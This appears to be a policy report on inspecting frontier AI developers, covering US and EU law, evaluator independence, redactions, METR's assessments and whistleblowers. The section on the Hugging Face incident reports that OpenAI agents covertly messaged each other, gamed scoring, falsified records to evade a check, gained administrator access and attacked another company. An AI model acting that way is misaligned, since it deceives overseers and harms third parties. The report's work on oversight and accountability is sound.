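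A signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The main pressure on signatories is the risk of bad publicity and stricter rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

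*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that under such an arrangement a company shares only what it wants to. It notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. All three writers support whistleblowers and are hardly neutral, but those incidents are a fair test of whether companies volunteer bad news.

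California law offers one way to make the promises enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A signatory that wrote its Accord commitments into its framework could therefore be fined for breaking them. However, signatories don't have to include the commitments, and one that did could later revise its framework if it published and explained the change.

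### What the state laws and the EU AI Act allow

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act provides for inspections at a developer's offices. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act is similar, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for the companies the act will cover.

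| Law | Can anyone enter? | Can anyone demand documents? | Can anyone test a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Developers must file incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, but keep the underlying data | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | No | Much the same | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028, as far as the audit requires | The auditor, within the scope of the audit | The auditor, if the audit includes tests |
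| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | No | Yes, the AI Office | Yes, the AI Office or experts it appoints |

The California attorney general can still subpoena an AI company under the state's general investigative powers, as with any other business. But a subpoena usually follows a suspicion, while inspectors in an inspection program can examine companies that nobody suspects.

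In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) explained the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. For now, California relies much more on trust than on verification, and the report concluded that the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

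Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on how much access the auditors get and how free they are to report findings the companies dislike.

Only the EU gives officials direct access to models. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't let officials enter a company's premises, so they can't check on site whether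 it has left something out of its files. The EU's Digital Services Act does give the Commission a right of entry for very large online platforms.

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, but its definition excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps a model in-house might therefore try to deny the AI Office access to it.

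Private evaluators also have a role in the EU system through its Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that sign the Code must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Where appropriate, this may include access to the model's internal activity and to a version with minimal safeguards. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign can comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission's guidelines warn that they may face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about them.

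### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Until a government can inspect AI developers itself, it depends heavily on what they report. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York will give developers 72 hours from discovery to report incidents covered by its law.

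The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. California's reportable incidents include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except during tests designed to provoke deception. They include unauthorized access to model weights only when death or injury results, so a developer whose weights were stolen would have no duty to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt. Kodama and Chen list serious security breaches, including stolen weights, among the incidents that signatories to the EU's Code must report within five days. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

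California's reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful competitor. This is one reason to let inspectors compare a company's reports with its internal logs.

### When a US inspector needs a warrant

Any American law that sends officials into a developer's offices must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court applied it to business premises in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), after a warehouse owner refused to admit a fire inspector who had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector, and the Court ruled that Congress had acted unconstitutionally in authorizing workplace inspections without a warrant.

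An inspection warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. In *Barlow's*, the Court said that the inspector need not suspect a particular violation, and that a general plan for choosing workplaces by neutral criteria would be enough. A judge can also issue the warrant before the company knows about it. An AI inspectorate could therefore visit every frontier developer on a fixed schedule, or choose dates at random, and still arrive unannounced.

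The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners expect close supervision when they enter the business. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Even in these industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the business and that inspections without warrants be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also make clear to owners what to expect and limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

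Whether frontier AI would qualify is uncertain. The Court read the exception narrowly in *Patel*, and a few recent disclosure laws are much less demanding than the licensing and detailed record-keeping required of gun dealers. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Court rejected the idea that an industry must have a long history of regulation, giving nuclear power as an example of a new industry that could pose enormous dangers. The majority in *Patel* also observed that hotels posed no clear and significant risk to the public, which would be harder to say of companies whose AI agents have broken into other people's computers. A court might accept a detailed inspection law for frontier developers, but it would be much less likely to accept a single clause letting officials enter whenever they liked. Legislators can avoid this risk by including a warrant procedure.

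Officials usually need no warrant to demand documents, but the demand must be relevant and limited. Under *Patel*, the government can't punish a business for refusing until the business has had a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A challenge could take weeks, so an inspection law should require companies to preserve the records in the meantime.

None of this applies to METR's work at Anthropic, because the company consented. But the Fourth Amendment may still apply to a compulsory scheme that uses private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. The same question could arise if a state forces a company to admit an auditor.

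### Proposals for a federal law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Department of Energy broad powers, is the federal bill closest to compulsory inspection. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic has also proposed legislation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A federal law on these lines would override state rules on the specific safety functions it covered, though states could still regulate areas such as child safety and consumer protection. It could therefore replace strong state inspection provisions with weaker federal ones. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a broader law that would require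 both audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Under the September pledges, a company could end the arrangement with its evaluators when it became inconvenient. A legal requirement would prevent that, but it would still matter who chose the evaluators and on what terms.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on September 18. They welcomed the companies' interest in embedded evaluators and set five minimum conditions for taking the results seriously:

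1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety.
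4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators' funding should be secure even after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The exceptions should protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic has made most progress on the second condition, with three organizations already involved. Its October arrangement with METR fell well short of the third, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is closer to the Forum's terms in one respect, since OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. The fourth condition is difficult to meet by voluntary agreement, because a company that promises not to sue an evaluator can still choose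 a different one next year.

Some signatories have a stake in the subject. One is the chief executive of Transluce, which OpenAI engaged two months later, and several others run organizations that test or certify AI. Their organizations would gain work if every company embedded evaluators. But the ban on other significant business with frontier companies could cost some of them money, so the conditions do not only serve the signatories' interests. The letter has no legal force, but a government could turn most of it into conditions for accrediting auditors.

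### When the company chooses and pays its inspector

Letting a company choose its inspector can distort the results even if every inspector is honest. Suppose ten evaluators could examine a company's monitoring, and nine of them would report a particular weakness that the tenth considers minor. If an outside body assigns one at random, there is a 90% chance that the inspector will report the weakness. If the company knows the evaluators' views and can choose among them, it can reduce that chance to zero by picking the tenth.

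Payment creates a second problem, because an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to go easy. Enron, an energy company, is the standard example from financial auditing. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a harsh audit could have put more than the audit fee at risk. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audited. It also gave independent board members the job of hiring auditors and set up a body to inspect the auditors, but companies continued to pay for their own audits.

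Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the same concern. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture makes much of its money helping other organizations use AI, and in December 2025 the two companies had already formed a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, Anthropic's model. These ties are hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other business. Anthropic was open about part of the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company, in its announcement of the partnership, said pooled or government funding would be better.

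OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, raises a different doubt. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal may reflect well on Goodfire's motives, but a potential buyer can influence an evaluator without paying for an audit, so a rule that covered only fees would miss that influence.

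Anthropic has proposed two remedies for a federal law, according to The Decoder. The first would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. The second, a system for rating and assigning evaluators, would stop "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient one. If "no financial ties" rules out even the fee for the evaluation, someone other than the developer has to pay the evaluator. A compulsory levy like the one on banks could fund this, provided that a developer's contribution did not depend on the result.

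Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in which an outside body randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors could also earn more for accuracy. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve on its own.

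Emissions from a chimney are fairly easy to remeasure, but two evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers. Rating evaluators by how often they agree could therefore punish the better one. One alternative is to plant known problems, such as a gap in a monitor's coverage, and see which evaluators find them. This would test skill and effort, though an evaluator could find every planted flaw and still write a lenient report about the real ones.

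A pooled fund should not be hard to finance. An AAL-3 audit, which Brundage and colleagues priced at several million dollars a year, would cost the smallest company subject to SB 53's stricter duties around 1% of its revenue, and the leading developers a far smaller share. Qualified people are much scarcer. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a lottery among so few evaluators would keep assigning the same ones. People also move between the developers, the evaluators and the government. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report on California's law, one writer is now at Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and one adviser is at OpenAI. A ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many qualified people. Until the field grows, a regulator would do better to publish those ties, keep people off cases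 involving recent employers, and assign each company two evaluators from different organizations.

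## Carrying out an inspection and publishing the findings

An inspection begins with an agreement on its terms. The inspectors then collect records, interview staff, run tests and write up their findings in private. Before publishing, they negotiate with the company over what it wants removed. METR went through most of these steps in its assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR called its access to the company's internal data unprecedented, but most of its best evidence was never made public.

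### Terms and staffing

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Anthropic also had the right to redact material, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

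According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or about 28 weeks of one person's time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers measure the use of their models), most of which METR used to analyze data. Donors fund METR's work, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months. METR would therefore lose little money if it lost a developer's goodwill, but it could lose its access.

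### Records and interviews

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores, computing records, and data on pretraining (a model's initial training on huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards successful attempts). It also shared its own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

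One of the most useful records showed when unreleased models had become available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the newer internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

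METR also interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two of work, and that with AI help they now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. Interviews like these can suggest possible causes that a graph of benchmark scores cannot, but fifteen people are not a representative sample of a large company.

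Staff opinion was even weaker evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees voted with emoji and reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra worked out how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with models that improve only twice as fast. A model's capabilities grow through extra training compute and better algorithms. If growth in compute stays the same while total growth doubles, better algorithms have to make up the difference. If they supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's rough figure. Cotra widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

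Better algorithms in turn require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, that work has to increase by the square of the improvement, or about 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times. The match with the Slack polls is mildly reassuring but not strong confirmation, since small changes to the assumptions would change the answer a lot.

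### Testing the estimate

In its pilot with four companies earlier in 2026, METR had been able to test internal models itself. At Anthropic it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so instead of testing them it checked how well the company's own scores supported a conclusion.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

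That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. Those choices account for the range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look bigger than it was.

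METR's overall judgment that progress had roughly doubled therefore also relied on other evidence, much of it now redacted. Most of the team, but not all, reached that judgment, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a factor of two, which is well inside all of these ranges except the comparison with other developers, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

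The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

### The private report

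A private report lets a company correct mistakes before they become public, but it also lets the company press for gentler language. METR separated the two fairly well in its four-company pilot, which ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information about it METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft one week before publication as notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

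The pilot examined whole companies and was not tied to the release of any particular model, so METR could repeat it at regular intervals. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Companies could leave the pilot silently until they approved the use of their information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company left after seeing its private report.

METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good model for handling corrections. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. The original found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because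 of other evidence, including its own tests. An appendix set out the differences between the two reviews, so readers could see both the original criticism and Anthropic's response.

It also helps if inspectors can see what a company plans to redact. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted and redacted drafts of its report on whether its models might covertly undermine people's work. In a similar review the following March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. An inspector who has read both versions can at least tell the public whether the missing passages would make the company look better or worse.

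In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed for METR the claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment here means models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They could not publish those examples, but they told readers what they had concluded from them.

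### What companies can remove

Redaction terms vary even between inspections by the same organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the redaction terms for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Inspection | What the company could remove or block | What the inspectors could disclose about it |
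|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
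| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Timing explains some of the differences at Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after Anthropic's October 15 announcement about independent evaluators, but had agreed to do the work before it. They had less access to information than the announcement described, and they expected different terms to govern later work. The acceleration assessment began in August and ended two weeks after the announcement. METR's statement on it mentions no veto but gives Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. A reader needs the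 date of the agreement as well as the date of the report to know which terms applied to an inspection.

Anthropic's right to redact affected the published findings much more than its right to veto did. Anthropic removed nothing from a review that it could have blocked, then removed a majority of METR's most informative evidence from an assessment with no stated veto. The review drew on a document that Anthropic had already written for others to read, while the assessment drew on data about how the company improves its models. Cotra noted that the missing material included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, it also included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

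The report's table of disclosed and withheld evidence partly made up for the redactions, but METR found some of them hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and useful to competitors.

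McCandlish's argument is stronger for some kinds of evidence than others. A description of a training method could help a competitor copy it. A statement that an unnamed internal indicator had doubled would help competitors much less, and the public would learn a good deal from it. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions were of each kind without seeing what was removed. An agreement could require the company to provide a summary, a range or a rounded figure whenever it removes a number that supports a main finding.

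### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI took a different approach in November 2026, giving separate assignments to Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for studying AI models. In its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

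Apollo's team has four months to test its four claims about subversion. In the first of two stages, OpenAI is to give the team selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how the company intervened in training. Apollo will also see the monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged. It plans one report on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Both are to list the questions Apollo could not assess.

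METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, and it can sample checkpoints, recorded attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a further METR assessment of its monitors. In October, METR described an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

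Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but work done mainly for OpenAI's staff could improve safety while the public learns little about the company's conduct.

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

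The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team and a formal attestation commits the company to a statement that others can later hold against it. But the rule is least useful when an employee contradicts the company. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs show a week without alerts, Apollo may be able to confirm this without OpenAI's help. If the manager gave the order in conversation and the logs are incomplete, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. It would help Apollo to ask for the relevant records before asking for an attestation, so that it knows what it can prove on its own.

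The assessments also started a dispute over Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall short of the pledge, but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, and Mowshowitz hoped the company would build on them to provide the fuller access Altman had promised.

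On the terms OpenAI announced, Mowshowitz is right. Employees can follow a surprising result from one project to another, while an assessor with access to "selected" models has to know what to ask for. There are good reasons to limit access to what a question requires. A four-month study of training incentives, for example, doesn't need OpenAI's customer data. But Altman's promise did not include that limit. OpenAI could narrow the gap by letting assessors see a full list of its internal models and training runs and choose which to examine.

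### Investigating after an incident

An investigation after an incident has to establish what happened, often while the company is still finding out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit known software flaws. Faults in the test had made some tasks impossible. Agents meant to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages on an internal system, and many looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. Some of them then worked together to attack Hugging Face.

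OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on July 29, about two weeks after the attack ended. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had seven questions to answer, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was reasonable given the impossible tasks, but the answer could also shift some of the blame away from the models.

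Wijk and colleagues originally planned to spend two days on site, but they returned twice, for a total of six days, because they had doubts about their data. They had first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts could show how the attackers worked, but not how other agents behaved. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. OpenAI also provided a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files.

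The extra data corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase of some large project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. They would have missed this if they had stopped after two days.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the investigators' AI tools could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off safeguards that had been blocking the analysis of hacking. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the investigators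 from recreating the situation to see what the model would do. After a US air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of the wreckage. An AI investigator would need a comparable right to have a model preserved and to test it under supervision.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to understand how the scoring worked more than to steal answers. They believed a second check would examine how they had obtained their results, and they put a lot of effort into falsifying their own records to get past it, though OpenAI had never run such a check. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI released a technical report at about the same time. That report drew partly on the outside investigation, which had itself used data from OpenAI,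 so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent action that produced it. The results helped them estimate that about 10% of the activity was missing. With a sample of that size, the true share could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower.

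Some doubts remained, partly because the investigators relied on AI tools to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Those tools flagged 96 cases of falsified records but missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. All the falsification the investigators found was small and obvious, and subtler cases would have been harder to notice. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator permissions on a system that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

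The investigators did not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR has proposed that investigations after serious incidents should look for root causes in particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, and suggested that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower ones, and its value depends partly on whether someone also carries out the longer kind.

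### Signs of a failing inspection

A company can cite a good inspection of a narrow subject as if it had answered a broader question. After the Hugging Face attack, the public had an obvious interest in knowing whether OpenAI's safeguards had failed and whether its planned fixes would work. The inspection's agreed scope excluded both questions, as well as the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and their use of unauthorized message boards during training since May. The investigators listed these exclusions in their report. Readers should be more suspicious of a report that doesn't list its exclusions, or of a company that cites a report without mentioning the exclusions it lists.

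Inspections are also weaker when they rely on evidence that only the company can confirm. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not search OpenAI's systems for other transcripts. OpenAI also estimated that the copied messages covered at least 95% of the unauthorized communication on that internal system. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. At Anthropic, METR relied on the company's benchmark scores for models that METR never tried.

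Inspectors can reduce this dependence by checking a sample. The Hugging Face transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators reconstructed the times and asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to test their method. At Anthropic, an evaluator could have chosen a few benchmarks and one unreleased model, then watched the company rerun the tests. Matching scores would not prove that all the others were right, but a mismatch would be a good reason to look further.

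Softened findings are harder to detect for readers, who never see the harsher version. METR has acknowledged that in its four-company pilot it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. METR said its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices, though it stood by its conclusions.

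An inspector may be right to leave out a weak claim, but one who needs to be invited back has a reason to judge unflattering claims weaker than flattering ones. The Hugging Face investigators described a similar pressure. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and this affected how they drafted and redacted theirs. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Companies should be able to correct facts, but inspectors could record every other change they make at a company's request and give that record to a regulator.

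Redaction can also force readers to rely largely on the inspector's word. In the Hugging Face case, the private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers could still follow most of the argument. Cotra, one of the investigators, thought a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as hers, although the team had not published its prompts or code.

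Readers can check much less of the acceleration assessment, and METR said they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The published benchmark scores are compatible with anything from a slight speedup to nearly a tripling. Most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on a doubling is missing, so nobody outside the two organizations could have noticed if METR had misread it.

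Cotra points out that secrecy also makes it harder for companies to learn about one another's safety practices. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they rely mainly on what each of them publishes. Redactions that protect a company's methods for speeding up research may still be justified, but redacting how it monitors its agents could prevent other companies from copying a good practice or avoiding a bad one, though publishing some of those details would also help an attacker.

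A government could read the evidence without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this and thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report. Members of Congress would then know what METR knew, but they would need their own experts to interpret it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

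## Writing legal protection for insiders who report

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but AI developers can create many dangers without breaking any law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned executives that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that the executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Poor supervision of tests is not obviously illegal, so it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing one of those employees for warning the government before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

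Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, compare AI to Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those sites until 2005. AI is changing faster than file sharing did, so an employee who must identify a violation before reporting a danger may have to wait until after the harm.

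### The OpenAI exit contracts

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreements indefinitely barred anyone who signed from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI soon apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. But Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise did not change the law, and any developer could still offer its staff a similar contract.

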